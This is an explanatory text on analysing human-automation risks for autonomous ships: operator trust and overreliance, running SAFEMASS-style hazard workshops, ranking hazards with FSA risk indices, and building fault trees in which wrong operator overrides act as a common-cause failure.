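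Equipment alarms cause a similar problem. Øie and colleagues point out that extra sensors make a ship more reliable in some ways but give it more parts that can fail and raise alarms. They consider the risk greatest just before departure, when the crew is busy with cargo and a delay is expensive. Someone on deck may use a portable device to acknowledge a tank sensor alarm, planning to check it later. During the voyage, the faulty sensor could lead the automation to pump liquid between the wrong tanks. Each ignored alarm may look harmless, and the operator may not see how several faults combine. Showing only the critical alarms reduces the operator's load but can make it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

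### What the crews of other ships expect

Trust also affects people who have no control over the autonomous ship. In the night-time crossing, the smaller vessel's crew may know that the larger ship is autonomous, assume that its software will always avoid them, and hold their course instead of giving way. The software at first holds its course too, which leaves both vessels less time to avoid a collision. If the software then turns away, the crew learn that the ship will give way if they hold their course, so cautious software could encourage the behaviour it has to guard against.

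This hazard is plausible, but the experimental evidence, if anything, points the other way. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) gave people six encounters with a vessel described as crewed, unmanned or unknown. In the first version, 110 people, two-thirds of them naval cadets, chose their manoeuvres based on a chart and radar picture. In the second, 33 people steered in a simulator. The simulator group tended to pass farther from unmanned and unknown vessels than from crewed ones, and took longer to do so.

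Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also explained the relevant rule just before each encounter, so the experiment is a poor test of whether crews would neglect their duty to give way. A tired watchkeeper who meets the same autonomous ferry every night might behave differently from a cadet who has just read the rule.

A crew that makes an unusually wide turn around an autonomous ship may come close to another vessel. Some seafarers are wary for practical reasons. One of Aalberg and Kongsvik's respondents did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above 4 metres unless it took the same bad-weather route as everyone else. A hazard workshop should therefore consider both crews that leave all collision avoidance to the autonomous ship and crews that give it too much room.

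### Whether trust scores predict reliance

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to study trust. An owner who wants to use high scores as evidence that operators will use the system properly has to assume that the scores predict behaviour.

Conceição and colleagues tested a version of this by combining answers about topics such as reliability, familiarity and the developers' intentions into one confidence score, then dividing the 110 respondents into a high and a low group. They found no evidence that the two groups avoided the other vessels differently. The test was fairly weak, because splitting people at the midpoint discards most of the detail in their scores, and familiarity is not the same as trust. The respondents were also steering past an autonomous ship rather than supervising one.

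In *Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, Aalberg notes that bridge officers rely on the advanced autopilots they already have but strongly doubt that more automation will improve safety. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, these people detected 53 per cent of its failures, while the others detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but they leave this question to further research.

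The experiment by Poornikoo and colleagues gives the claim some support, since trust and monitoring both changed after the malfunction. The two findings are compatible, because a person's trust and behaviour may well change together over time even if a trust score taken on one day does not predict which of two operators will respond to an alarm.

A trust score is therefore poor evidence that an operator will respond. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues divide the available measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. For an approval, behaviour is the most relevant: how often the operator checks the picture, how soon they leave the cabin, and whether they override a correct turn by the automation. Such data are still scarce. A planned study listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, would test reliance directly.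 Participants will first navigate a simulated ship by hand, then supervise it while the automation makes a deliberately flawed decision.

### When heavy reliance is reasonable

One objection to the idea of overreliance is that it is rational to rely heavily on a system that is usually right. In the alarm example, 18,910 of the 20,000 encounters raise no alarm, and only 5 of these are dangerous. An operator who assumes an encounter is safe when no alarm sounds is right in 99.97 per cent of those cases. Distrust also has drawbacks. According to an article in The Psychologist, constant monitoring takes attention away from tasks that need a human and can defeat the purpose of automating.

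An operator who misses something was not necessarily complacent. Someone who checked the camera every 10 minutes could still miss an unlit boat through bad timing. Whether that was often enough depends on how often the operator should have looked, which people need to decide before an accident.

But being right most of the time is not enough when errors are so expensive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in ten of the dangerous encounters without an alarm would end in a collision costing €20 million, and that a one-minute check would prevent half of these collisions. The expected loss is then about €530 for every encounter without an alarm, dangerous or not. The check is worth about €260, far more than a minute of an officer's time, even though it almost never finds anything.

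Unlike the owner, the operator has to make an effort for each check, and may not see the benefit once in a whole career. After months of faultless sailing, it is understandable to check less often, and this will probably happen even on a well-run ship with conscientious officers. If the owner's risk assessment assumes that operators look at the camera every 5 minutes, but they have drifted to every 15, the ship has less protection than the owner is counting on.

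## Running a hazard identification workshop

In a hazard identification workshop (HAZID), experts go through the operation one function at a time and record the hazards they find in a log. The aim is to turn a general worry such as "overreliance" into specific events on a specific ship, which the analyst can later arrange in a fault tree. The SAFEMASS team held two workshops in 2019 and published both logs in full, so readers can see where the method worked and where it went wrong.

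### Preparing the workshop

The analyst first chooses the functions to study, which practitioners call nodes. For Part 1, Øie and colleagues chose eight, including voyage planning, cargo handling, navigation in transit and engine maintenance. For Part 2, they focused mainly on navigation and added fire, search and rescue, and damage control.

The next step is to write scenarios, because a function that runs smoothly in a calm sea gives a group little to discuss. The Part 1 team wrote nine. Five are traffic situations, which the Part 2 team used again:

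| Traffic situation | Difficulty for the automation |
|---|---|
| A vessel from port should give way but holds its course | Deciding when to stop waiting and act |
| A vessel approaches from starboard while a second ship to starboard and a third astern hem the MASS in | It must give way but has no room to do so |
| Several sailing boats in a regatta try to cross | It cannot predict their next moves |
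| Kayaks and other pleasure craft crowd the water | It cannot tell a kayak from floating timber |
| A fishing vessel on a crossing course intends to turn round and tries to explain this | It does not understand the language or dialect |

The five scenarios are the night-time crossing, a storm on the planned route, a ship whose stability during loading differs from the calculated value, a bulk carrier with a damaged hatch, and a sailing boat in distress in mid-ocean. In all five traffic situations, the automation has at least detected that something is there. An analyst should therefore add one in which it misses a boat completely and no alarm sounds.

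The group needs a chair who knows the method, a scribe, someone who does the operator's job, and people who between them understand navigation, control software, human factors and the rules. A week before each workshop, the SAFEMASS team sent the outside participants the ship descriptions and the breakdown of functions. The chair's team went over the descriptions at the start, and returned to the relevant part of the breakdown before the group discussed each function.

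### The log, column by column

The Part 1 log has 13 columns. The table explains each one and shows a slightly shortened version of the group's entries in row 14, which concerns the night-time crossing.

| Column | What it records | Entry in row 14 |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Number of the row | 14 |
| Ship type | Which of the concept ships the hazard affects | All three |
| Operator presence | Where the operator is, on the scale from 0 to 3 | 1: backup, not on the bridge |
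| Boundary condition | The event that takes the ship out of normal operation | A ship from port does not give way, and the MASS calls the operator to the bridge |
| Operator role | The operator's share of the function | Monitoring |
| Operator task | What the operator has to do | Acknowledge the alarm |
| Information required | What the operator needs to know to do it | Which system needs help, how critical the alarm is, how close the ships will pass and when |
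| Guideword | The type of human error under discussion | Check omitted |
| Hazardous event | What goes wrong | "Operator deliberately does not attend bridge" |
| Cause | Why it happens | Alarm fatigue, misunderstood responsibility, accidents, overreliance |
| Consequence | What happens next | The automation carries on alone, and either succeeds or enters an MRC |
| Top event | The worst accident that could follow | Collision |
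| Safeguards | What prevents the event or limits its effects | None entered |

The first seven columns describe the situation, and the group can fill them in before anyone mentions a hazard. The "information required" column is easy to rush, but it often points to the cause. For example, if the operator needs to know how close the ships will pass and the portable alarm does not show it, the group has found a reason the operator may not hurry.

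Row 14 also shows why each important cause should have its own row. Fewer false alarms would help an operator with alarm fatigue, while an operator who relies too much on the software might need training in what it cannot do. If both causes are in one cell, a team could fix one and mark the row as closed.

For Part 2, Øie and colleagues reduced the log to ten columns. They dropped boundary condition, operator role and ship type, which was not needed because the three ships were identical. Headings above groups of rows describe the traffic situation instead. This shortens the log, but many rows no longer give the limit at which the operator has to act, so a reader cannot tell how much time the operator would have.

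### Turning tasks into hazards with guidewords

Guidewords make the search for hazards more systematic, because people asked what could go wrong tend to name accidents they have heard of. The SAFEMASS teams took their guidewords from SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which sorts errors by the kind of step that fails. The error codes begin with A for actions, C for checks, R for retrieving information, I for passing it on, S for selecting between options and D for decisions.

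The chair takes one task and applies the guidewords to it in turn. Suppose that an operator in a ROC is watching three ships and has to take control of ship 1 and turn it to starboard. These events are invented:

| Guideword | Hazardous event it suggests |
|---|---|
| A8, operation omitted | The operator never takes control |
| A2, operation mistimed | The operator turns the ship too late to pass clear |
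| A6, right operation on wrong object | The operator turns ship 2 |
| A7, wrong operation on right object | The operator turns ship 1 to port, towards the other vessel |
| A9, operation incomplete | The operator starts the turn but straightens out too soon |
| C1, check omitted | The operator does not check for another vessel to starboard |
| R1, information not obtained | The camera picture fails to load, so the operator steers from the chart alone |
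| I1, information not communicated | At the change of watch, nobody mentions that ship 1 is in manual mode |
| D2, incorrect decision based on right information | The operator sees the situation correctly but cancels a turn that the automation was right to make |

In Part 2, guideword A6 from the code list for actions helped the group identify a hazard it described as "correct control on wrong ship". The recorded causes were complexity, stress, ships that are hard to tell apart on the screen, and having only one bridge operator. A6 does not appear in the Part 1 log, where each crew has only one ship to steer.

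A full search takes longer than most workshops allow. The two SAFEMASS logs use 17 guidewords between them. Applying all 17 to each of ten tasks, at five minutes per guideword, would take about 14 hours, or two full working days. The chair therefore has to choose which guidewords suit each task, preferably before the workshop and with a record of those left out.

Once the group has identified an event, it needs to find the causes. SAFEMASS used a list from IMO's guidelines as a prompt. The list covers personal factors such as fatigue, organisational factors such as too small a crew, features of the task such as competing demands, and working conditions such as noise or a badly designed display. It doesn't include trust or modes. Asking which mode the operator thinks the system is in, and what the operator has seen this system do before, would fill this gap.

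Guidewords only help if the group uses them to search for hazards. One row in the Part 2 log describes an operator who overrides the ship in strong wind and current because they do not trust it. Its guideword is "operation incomplete", although the operator completed an action that may have been a mistake from the start. "Incorrect decision" would fit better, but the log contains no decision guidewords. The group may have thought of some hazards first and chosen guidewords afterwards. Those hazards are still valid, but choosing guidewords this way does not help the group find new ones.

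### What the two workshops produced

Both workshops took place at DNV GL's head office in Høvik, Norway.

| | Part 1: small crew on board | Part 2: operators in a ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–12 September 2019 | 15–16 October 2019 |
| Participants | 11, including 6 from DNV GL | 8, including 5 from DNV GL |
| Other organisations | European Maritime Safety Agency, Norwegian Maritime Authority, Finnish transport agency Traficom, Wilhelmsen Ship Management, Norwegian Shipowners' Association | European Maritime Safety Agency, Norwegian Maritime Authority, Wilhelmsen Ship Management |
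| Rows in the log | 57 | 50 |
| Used in the fault trees | 38 | 45 |
| Discussed separately | 17 | 5 |
| Left to other parts of the log | 2 | 0 |

A higher share of the Part 2 rows went into the fault tree, mostly because Part 2 had a narrower subject. Part 1 also covered mooring, firefighting and evacuation, among other things, which did not fit naturally into a fault tree for a collision or a capsize. An analyst who reads only the fault trees would miss one of the rows that Øie and colleagues discussed separately, about a ship in a narrow channel with shifting sandbanks, where avoiding another vessel could mean running aground.

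The scenarios strongly influenced what the groups found. In Part 1, 20 of the 57 rows come from two situations, the vessel that fails to give way and the ship that is hemmed in. In Part 2, 23 of the 50 rows concern the ROC itself. Some of these involve ordinary events, such as the next operator getting stuck in traffic, somebody being burned by spilled coffee, or a fire drill emptying the room. Each could leave three ships without supervision at once, and a designer of navigation software might never think of them. In another row, an operator who believes they are training on a simulator may be working on the live system.

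That last hazard is close to mode confusion, but only two of the 107 rows refer directly to a mistake about modes. One, in Part 1, lists "Confusion of controller mode (operator or system)" as one of three causes of an operator interfering with the automation's plan. The other, in Part 2, describes an operator forgetting to put a ship back into automatic mode. Yet the summary of Part 1 lists mode confusion among the main risks. The accidents on *Royal Majesty*, *John S. McCain* and *Manawanui* suggest that it belongs there, but the workshops explored it much less thoroughly than late or missing responses to alarms.

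Everyone at the second workshop had also attended the first. This saved time on explanations, but it means the two logs are not independent. If both contain a hazard, that is weak evidence that another group would have found it.

### Three new rows for the night-time crossing

The rows below are invented and use the Part 1 columns that matter most here. In each row, the smaller vessel approaches from port and does not give way, the alarm has sounded, and the operator has reached the bridge. The worst outcome is a collision.

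| | Lost situational awareness | Mode confusion | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Judge whether the vessels will pass clear | Take control and turn to starboard | Monitor the automation's turn to starboard |
| **Information required** | Both vessels' speeds, and any change the automation is making | Whether the wheel or the software is steering | How far apart the vessels will pass if the turn continues |
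| **Guideword** | D3, incorrect decision based on wrong or missing information | A9, operation incomplete | D2, incorrect decision based on right information |
| **Hazardous event** | The operator expects to pass ahead and does nothing | The operator turns the wheel, but the software is still steering | The operator cancels a sound turn and goes back to the old course |
| **Cause** | The display shows the present speed, but not that the ship is slowing down | Taking control needs a second confirmation on another screen, and the wheel moves freely without it | The alarm distance is so long that it has called the operator out twice that night for vessels that later gave way |
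| **Consequence** | Both vessels reach the crossing point together | The operator looks for a steering fault while the distance closes | The vessels are on a collision course again, with less room |
| **Safeguard** | Show the predicted speed and passing distance | Sound a warning when somebody moves the wheel and it is not in control | Show the new passing distance before the operator confirms an override |

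The three operators are on the same bridge facing the same vessel, but each row leads to a different design change. If the cause in every row were "operator under stress", the safeguard would probably be "more training" each time.

### Ranking hazards with a risk index

A log of 50 or more rows usually needs an order of priority. A common way to set one comes from Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), the method IMO uses to support its rule-making. The group gives each hazard a frequency index and a severity index, and adds them:

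*risk index = frequency index + severity index*

*Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a proposal to IMO from Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), includes these example scales. "Equivalent fatalities" count injuries as fractions of a death.

| Index | Frequency per ship per year | Severity | Equivalent fatalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | Single or minor injuries | 0.01 |
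| 2 | 0.0001 | Multiple or severe injuries | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | One death or multiple severe injuries | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | Multiple deaths, loss of the ship | 10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 6 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | 10 | – | – |

Risk is frequency multiplied by severity, but the indices are logarithms, so the group can add them. Each extra point means ten times the risk. For values between the steps, Germany and IACS propose two formulas, with logarithms to base 10:

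*frequency index = 6 + log(frequency per ship per year)*

*severity index = 3 + log(equivalent fatalities)*

Suppose the group expects the cancelled turn in the last row above to cause one collision a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, with about ten deaths. The frequency index is 3 and the severity index is 4, so the risk index is 7. Now suppose a mooring failure severely injures somebody once a year in a fleet of ten ships. The frequency index is 5 and the severity index is 2, so the risk index is also 7. Each hazard causes an average of 0.01 equivalent fatalities per ship per year, although few people would consider them the same kind of problem.

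A group can easily combine the frequency of one event with the severity of another by mistake. Suppose an operator ignores about ten alarms a year, a frequency index of 7, and the worst outcome is a collision, with a severity index of 4. Adding the two gives a risk index of 11, which would mean 100 deaths a year on a ship with a crew of four. The group should estimate how often an ignored alarm ends in a collision. If one in 10,000 does, the frequency index falls to 3 and the risk index to 7. A log with a column for the worst accident, like the one SAFEMASS used, makes this mistake more likely.

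A severity scale that stops at 4, "multiple deaths", makes very large accidents look less risky than they are. By the formula, an accident that kills 1,000 people has a severity index of 6. At the lowest frequency index of 1, its risk index is 7, but a group using the shorter scale would record 5 and understate the risk a hundredfold. Germany and IACS suggest indices above 4 for such accidents, and want groups to assess rare catastrophes properly instead of discarding them because they are rare. They also propose that a group may skip ranking if every relevant hazard goes on to the risk analysis.

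IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) reports that IMO's committees have since approved a new revision of the guidelines. None of the FSA studies it lists is about autonomous ships, so analysts have no IMO-reviewed model to take frequencies from.

SAFEMASS did not rank its hazards. Neither log has columns for frequency, severity score or risk index, in line with the decision by Øie and colleagues not to quantify risk. That was reasonable, because a group can score a hazard with very little evidence, and the score then looks more certain than the opinion it is based on.

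However, the Part 1 team still had to decide which accidents to analyse, and chose them largely by how often each appeared in the log as the worst outcome. This is also a form of ranking, and a questionable one. Collision appears so often partly because the team wrote five traffic scenarios. If it had written five fire scenarios, fire might have come first. There are other good reasons to choose collision, but its frequency in the log adds little support. A rough ranking into high, medium and low, with a sentence of reasoning for each, would have been easier to challenge.

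### How a workshop goes wrong

The clearest warning sign is a cause that is named but not explained. In one Part 1 row, the tension in the mooring lines exceeds its limit and the operator fails to reduce it. The causes given are "Technical" and "Human error", which together cover almost anything. The chair should have kept asking why until the answer was something somebody could change. For example, the operator may be on deck while the tension readings are on the bridge. The Part 2 row on failing to restore automatic mode has the same weakness. Its causes are task, individual, organisational, external and technical factors, which are checklist headings with no answers filled in.

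Repeated entries are another sign. Of the 13 rows about the hemmed-in ship, 11 list the same consequence, "Escalation of situation, less time to avoid collision". That applies to nearly any delay at sea, so the analyst cannot learn from it whether the automation is still steering or whether the operator has made matters worse.

Partly filling in the log before the workshop can steer the group. The SAFEMASS team filled in the descriptions of the operation, the boundary conditions and the operator's response beforehand to make better use of two days. This saved needed time, since 57 rows in perhaps 14 working hours leaves about 15 minutes for each. But people find it easier to improve a row than to point out that one is missing, and in both workshops most of the people present worked for the company that had prepared the log. The reports do not include the earlier versions, so readers cannot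 tell how much the groups changed. Eight Part 1 rows, on fire, evacuation, blackout and emergency communication, lie outside both the chosen functions and the nine scenarios, which suggests that the discussion was not confined to the plan. An analyst can measure the group's changes by keeping the pre-filled log and counting the rows that the group added, deleted or rewrote. Leaving the hazard columns empty also helps to avoid steering the group.

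The group may also lack anyone who does the work. SAFEMASS did better on this than its participants' job titles suggest. Four of the 11 people at the first workshop were master mariners, qualified to command a ship. One had more than ten years at sea as a deck officer, and another had served as a captain. Two of the four also attended the second workshop. But all four had moved to jobs ashore, and the participants' profiles list nobody who was standing watches at the time or had supervised ships from a ROC. Former captains can judge a crossing situation well, but they are less likely to know how an operator behaves in the fourth hour of watching three ships that need no intervention. Hardly anyone could have told them in 2019. Companies now supervise ships from shore every day, so there is much less excuse for holding a workshop in 2026 without a working remote operator.

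Finally, a group can easily overlook the case in which the automation is right and the operator overrides it, because most scenarios begin with automation that needs the operator's help. SAFEMASS did include this case in its regatta scenario, where one row reads "Operator does not trust any of the options (although one is correct)", and the operator then overrides the system. The causes are a lack of trust and "Excessive belief in own capacity". The row on interfering with the automation's plan is similar, as is the Part 2 row on wind and current. The regatta and interference rows, both in Part 1, have no safeguards, whereas a single scenario has six rows on an operator who fails to answer an alarm. If a log has many rows in which the operator does too little and none in which the operator does too much, the group has probably treated the operator only as a safeguard.

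## Building a fault tree

A hazard log lists what can go wrong, but not which hazards could cause an accident alone and which are harmless unless something else fails too. To find this out, the analyst builds a fault tree, starting from one accident and working backwards. At every step, the analyst asks what must have happened for each event to occur.

### Events, gates and cut sets

The accident at the top of the tree is called the top event. Basic events are at the ends of the branches, where the analyst has stopped looking for causes, and intermediate events lie in between. Some branches end instead in an undeveloped event, which the analyst could break down further but does not because it is outside the study or data are lacking.

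Gates show how events combine. Under an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. A problem and the failure of the safeguard against it normally go under an AND gate, because the accident requires both. Alternative causes go under an OR gate.

If two events have probabilities p and q, and neither makes the other more or less likely, then:

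*AND gate: p × q*

*OR gate: p + q − (p × q), which is close to p + q when both are small*

If p and q are both 0.01, the AND gate gives 0.0001 and the OR gate gives about 0.02, so choosing the wrong gate would change the result by a factor of about 200.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary, so that preventing any one of them would block that route to the accident. *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, 2026) uses minimal cut sets to identify the main routes to an accident for a remotely controlled cargo ship in the North Sea. Cut sets are useful even without probabilities, because they show where a single event is enough to cause the accident and the ship has no other safeguard against it.

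### From the hazard log to a tree

Most of the material for the tree is already in the log. The worst outcome becomes the top event, and each hazardous event becomes an event lower down. The failure of each safeguard is added as a separate event, under an AND gate with the event the safeguard should have stopped.

The example below uses four hazards from the night-time crossing: the operator who deliberately stays away from the bridge, and the three invented rows on lost situational awareness, mode confusion and misplaced trust. The analyst could proceed as follows:

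1. Define the top event precisely, as "the ship collides with a vessel from port that should have given way". "Collision" alone would also bring in drifting boats and ships at anchor.
2. Ask what this requires. The other vessel must fail to turn in time, and the ship must fail to avoid it, so the gate is AND.
3. Ask how the ship could fail to avoid it. Either the automation fails and the operator does not rescue the ship, or the automation is succeeding and the operator undoes its work. This gate is OR.
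4. Place each hazard under the event it helps to cause.

The result is a small tree with six basic events, A to F:

- **Collision with the vessel from port** (AND)
  - A: The other vessel does not turn in time
  - The ship does not avoid it (OR)
    - The automation fails and the operator does not rescue the ship (AND)
      - B: The automation neither avoids the vessel nor reaches an MRC
      - The operator does not rescue the ship (OR)
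        - C: The operator stays away from the bridge
        - D: The operator expects to pass ahead and does nothing
        - E: The operator turns a wheel that is not in control
    - F: The operator cancels a sound turn and returns to the collision course

The minimal cut sets are A-B-C, A-B-D, A-B-E and A-F. Three of the operator's errors (C, D and E) lead to a collision only if the automation has also failed (B), but cancelling a correct turn (F) can lead to one without that failure. Nothing in the log distinguished this hazard from the others.

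### The SAFEMASS collision tree

The Part 1 tree has the same basic shape but is much larger. In an appendix, Øie and colleagues trace each basic event up to the collision and write "AND" where events must coincide. The main gates are:

| Event | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Collision | An early error leaves little room to manoeuvre AND last-minute avoidance fails |
| Early error | The other vessel navigates wrongly OR the MASS does OR communication fails |
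| The MASS fails to communicate | Its automatic system fails AND the operator fails as a backup |
| Last-minute avoidance fails | The other vessel fails to avoid the MASS AND the MASS fails to avoid the other vessel |
| The MASS takes no effective action | The automation cannot regain normal operation AND cannot enter an MRC AND the operator does not correct this |

In the night-time crossing, the early error comes from the other vessel. Its officer may be asleep, its rudder may have jammed, or its crew may be relying on the MASS to keep clear. In another encounter, the error could come from the MASS itself, through faulty software or a wrong setting that the operator or a technician ashore entered long beforehand.

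Communication is the next stage. Øie and colleagues describe it as a safeguard, because the vessels can still agree by radio on how to pass. If so, failed communication should combine with a navigation error through an AND gate. Their appendix has no AND gate here, so failed communication alone would count as an early error. That is hard to defend because, as Øie and colleagues themselves note, ships can avoid a collision under the COLREGs without their crews talking to each other.

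If the early stages fail, both vessels have a last chance to avoid the collision. But the same cause can make a vessel fail at both stages, because an officer who slept through the early stage is probably still asleep. The AND gate between the two stages therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

The MASS can fail at this point by making a wrong manoeuvre or by not making the right one. The wrong manoeuvre may come from the software or from an operator who overrides it. The appendix joins the two failures with AND, while the accompanying text joins them with "or". The gate should be OR, because a ship that holds its course into the other vessel collides without making a wrong manoeuvre. Anyone who reuses this tree should check this gate first, because the main finding depends on it.

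### Following the operator's branch

The operator's branch appears twice in the tree, once for communication and once for last-minute avoidance. Both copies have the same four basic events, any one of which is enough for the operator to fail. The causes below are for last-minute avoidance.

| Basic event | Causes that Øie and colleagues list |
|---|---|
| The operator does not learn of the problem | The operator on duty misses the alarm, because of noise, a fault or a device left behind, and the second operator is asleep, sick or otherwise unavailable |
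| The operator deliberately does not come | Overreliance, a heavy workload or too few crew, or a problem that does not seem critical |
| The operator cannot come in time | The operator on duty is too far from the bridge, and the second operator is unavailable |
| The operator comes but fails | Faded skills, stress and lack of time, more trust in the automation than in their own ability, or unsuitable displays |

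Two of these events require both operators to fail, which amounts to an AND gate that the list of causes doesn't show. One operator's deliberate decision to stay away can also stop the second operator from responding. Øie and colleagues recommend alerting the off-duty operator if nobody acknowledges the alarm, so an operator who acknowledges it from the engine room and carries on working would prevent that alert.

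Lateness is hard to represent in a fault tree because each event must either happen or not. In the time budget for the night-time crossing, the last effective manoeuvre had to begin when the vessels were 2 miles apart. An operator who reaches the bridge 30 seconds before that point has no time to understand the situation. One analyst might record this as "cannot come in time" and another as "comes but fails". The analyst can avoid the ambiguity by setting a limit for the event above these two in the tree, such as "operator not in effective control at 2 miles".

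### How one override removes two safeguards

The most important finding of Part 1 is that an operator who overrides working automation removes both of the ship's last safeguards, even though these appear to back each other up. When an encounter becomes critical, the automation tries to avoid the other vessel or enter an MRC, and the operator steps in if the automation cannot cope. An operator who wrongly takes control stops the automation from reaching a safe state, and can no longer rescue the ship because they are now the source of the danger.

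Øie and colleagues conclude that mode confusion and distrust can make the operator the source of a common cause failure, which defeats two or more safeguards at once. A more typical example is a power cut that stops two pumps. In the operator's case, one safeguard (the operator) disables the other, so a single mistake still defeats both.

Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose that in dangerous encounters, meaning those that will end in a collision unless the ship acts, the automation fails with a probability of 0.01. The operator then fails to rescue the ship in 0.1 of those cases. An analyst who considers only this route gets:

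*0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 collision in 1,000 dangerous encounters*

Now suppose that when the automation is working, the operator wrongly overrides it and causes a collision in 0.005 of cases:

*0.001 + (0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.006, or 6 collisions in 1,000*

The true risk is about six times the first estimate, and wrong overrides account for five of every six collisions. An analyst who followed the AND gate in the appendix and multiplied 0.005 by 0.001 would get 0.000005, which is more than a thousand times too low. Multiplication is wrong here because the override itself causes the other failures.

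The next table gives collisions per 100,000 dangerous encounters under different assumptions. The last column assumes that nobody can intervene at all.

| Assumption changed | Automation fails, no rescue | Wrong override | Total | Without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 495 | 595 | 1,000 |
| The operator fails to rescue half as often | 50 | 495 | 545 | 1,000 |
| The automation fails a tenth as often | 10 | 500 | 510 | 100 |
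| Wrong overrides are half as frequent | 100 | 248 | 348 | 1,000 |

With the original figures, the operator prevents 900 collisions and causes 495, so the ship is safer with an operator. That would no longer hold if the probability of a wrong override rose from 0.005 to about 0.009. Making the automation ten times more reliable reduces total collisions by only 14 per cent, and the operator then causes more collisions than they prevent. An owner therefore cannot assume that better software will reduce risk in proportion. This result does not justify removing the operator, because the figures are invented and operators may override less as the automation improves.

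The 0.005 is the weak point in the calculation, because SAFEMASS offers no estimate for it. The figure covers only overrides that end in a collision. Many wrong overrides would do no harm, because the operator steers clear by hand or the other vessel turns away. The 0.1 may be too low, because it applies only when somebody knows the automation has failed. If one failure in five is silent, with no alarm and nobody watching, the operator cannot rescue the ship from it. The operator's average chance of failure then rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the first column of the table from 100 to 280. The missed object is another common cause, since it defeats the automation, the MRC and the operator together.

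Heavy workload can have a similar effect. *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload* (Liu and Che, 2026) builds a fault tree for a ship supervised by a ROC. It scores the visual, auditory, mental and physical demands of each stage of the operator's work, and assumes that errors become more likely above a total of 25.

| Stage of the operator's work | Score |
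|---|---|
| Monitoring and noticing the alarm | 20.6 |
| Assessing the automation's proposed solution | 27.2 |
| Taking over and steering by hand | 41.6 |

When Liu and Che treated high workload as a common cause of the operator's errors, the probability that the ship fails to avoid a collision rose from about 0.011 to 0.050. Sensor failures also became more serious, because an overloaded operator is less able to make up for missing data. In encounters where the automation proposes a solution, a failure to collect the necessary data raised the probability of a collision by 0.14 at normal workload and by 0.79 at high workload.

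Liu and Che assumed several important inputs, including how strongly workload affects errors, so these results are more informative about the structure of the tree than about accidents at sea. Their tree also includes an operator who rejects a sound solution, either by misreading or by misjudging it. A collision then requires a further failure in manual control. This is more careful than the single override event in SAFEMASS because it separates the mistaken takeover from what the operator does next.

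### The trees for a ROC and for loss of stability

For Part 2, Øie and colleagues organised the tree by function instead of by the stages of an encounter.

| | Part 1: small crew on board | Part 2: ROC watching three ships |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | Collision with another vessel | The MASS fails to avoid a collision |
| Main branches | Early error AND failed last-minute avoidance | Failure of detection OR analysis OR planning OR action OR ROC supervision |
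| Other vessel | Has its own branches | Left out |
| Operator's typical failure | Does not reach the bridge | Does not notice that the automation has failed, or notices but cannot put it right |
| MRC | Part of last-minute avoidance | Only in the branch for lost supervision |
| Wrong override | A basic event | A cause of the automation's failure |

In the analysis, planning and action branches, a failure occurs only if the automation and the operator both fail. The appendix has no such AND gate in the detection branch. If the tree is taken literally, the ship would fail whenever the operator missed an object, even if the automation had detected it and was already turning the ship away. This is probably a mistake, but it would greatly inflate any failure probability calculated from the tree.

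A less obvious problem is how the tree treats a wrong override. One cause of "MASS system fails in action" is an operator who overrides the system out of distrust. This event sits under an AND gate with "Operator fails in action", so one mistake by the same person can satisfy both inputs. An analyst who multiplied the two probabilities would count the operator as a safeguard against their own override. The separate event in Part 1 makes the hazard much easier to see.

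The branch for lost supervision contains another common cause. If the ROC loses its data link or everybody leaves the room, the operator can no longer help with detection, analysis, planning or action. This removes the human part of four safeguards at once, possibly on all three ships. Safety then depends on each ship's automation and its ability to enter an MRC.

Øie and colleagues list several backups in this branch, but some are less independent than they look in the tree because they share causes of failure. The ROC loses power only if its main supply, secondary supply and battery backup all fail. But "loss of power from grid" is a listed cause for both the main and the secondary supply, so a single grid failure could leave the ROC with only its batteries. The ship loses its sensors only if radar, cameras, AIS and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) all fail, but power failure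 is a listed cause for each.

Part 1 also has a tree for loss of stability, in which the ship capsizes or sinks only if it is already unstable, it takes in water, and the automation and operator then respond wrongly. In most of the lower branches, the automation makes a mistake, such as miscalculating the ship's stability before departure, and nobody corrects it. The tree is useful mainly because it connects failures that occur days apart. A loose cargo hatch may seem unimportant in port, as may a poor choice of route in calm weather, but together they can let water into the hold during a storm.

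### Where the branches should stop

An analyst could ask for causes indefinitely. In both parts of SAFEMASS, the teams stopped where events became too correlated to treat as separate yes-or-no events under AND or OR gates.

For example, the listed causes of an operator deliberately staying away are overreliance, a heavy workload and a problem that does not seem critical. These often occur together, because an operator who trusts the automation is also likely to see the alarm as minor and their current task as more important. Suppose each cause is present in 5 per cent of calls. An OR gate that treats the causes as independent would predict that the operator stays away in about 14 per cent of calls, but if all three are present in the same calls, the true figure is only 5 per cent. An AND gate with the same independence assumption would give about 1 in 8,000, because it requires all three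 causes at once.

Trust and situational awareness also vary by degree, which a fault tree gate can't represent because each of its inputs is either true or false. For example, an operator may trust the automation slightly too much, or know where the other vessel is but not its speed.

As a result, the human failures appear mostly as causes listed beside the tree, not as events in it. The Part 1 appendix lists distrust and mode confusion as causes of the wrong override, and overreliance as a cause of three of the operator's basic events. No operator event in the collision tree is called a loss of situational awareness. The causes closest to it are stress, lack of time and displays that are slow to use.

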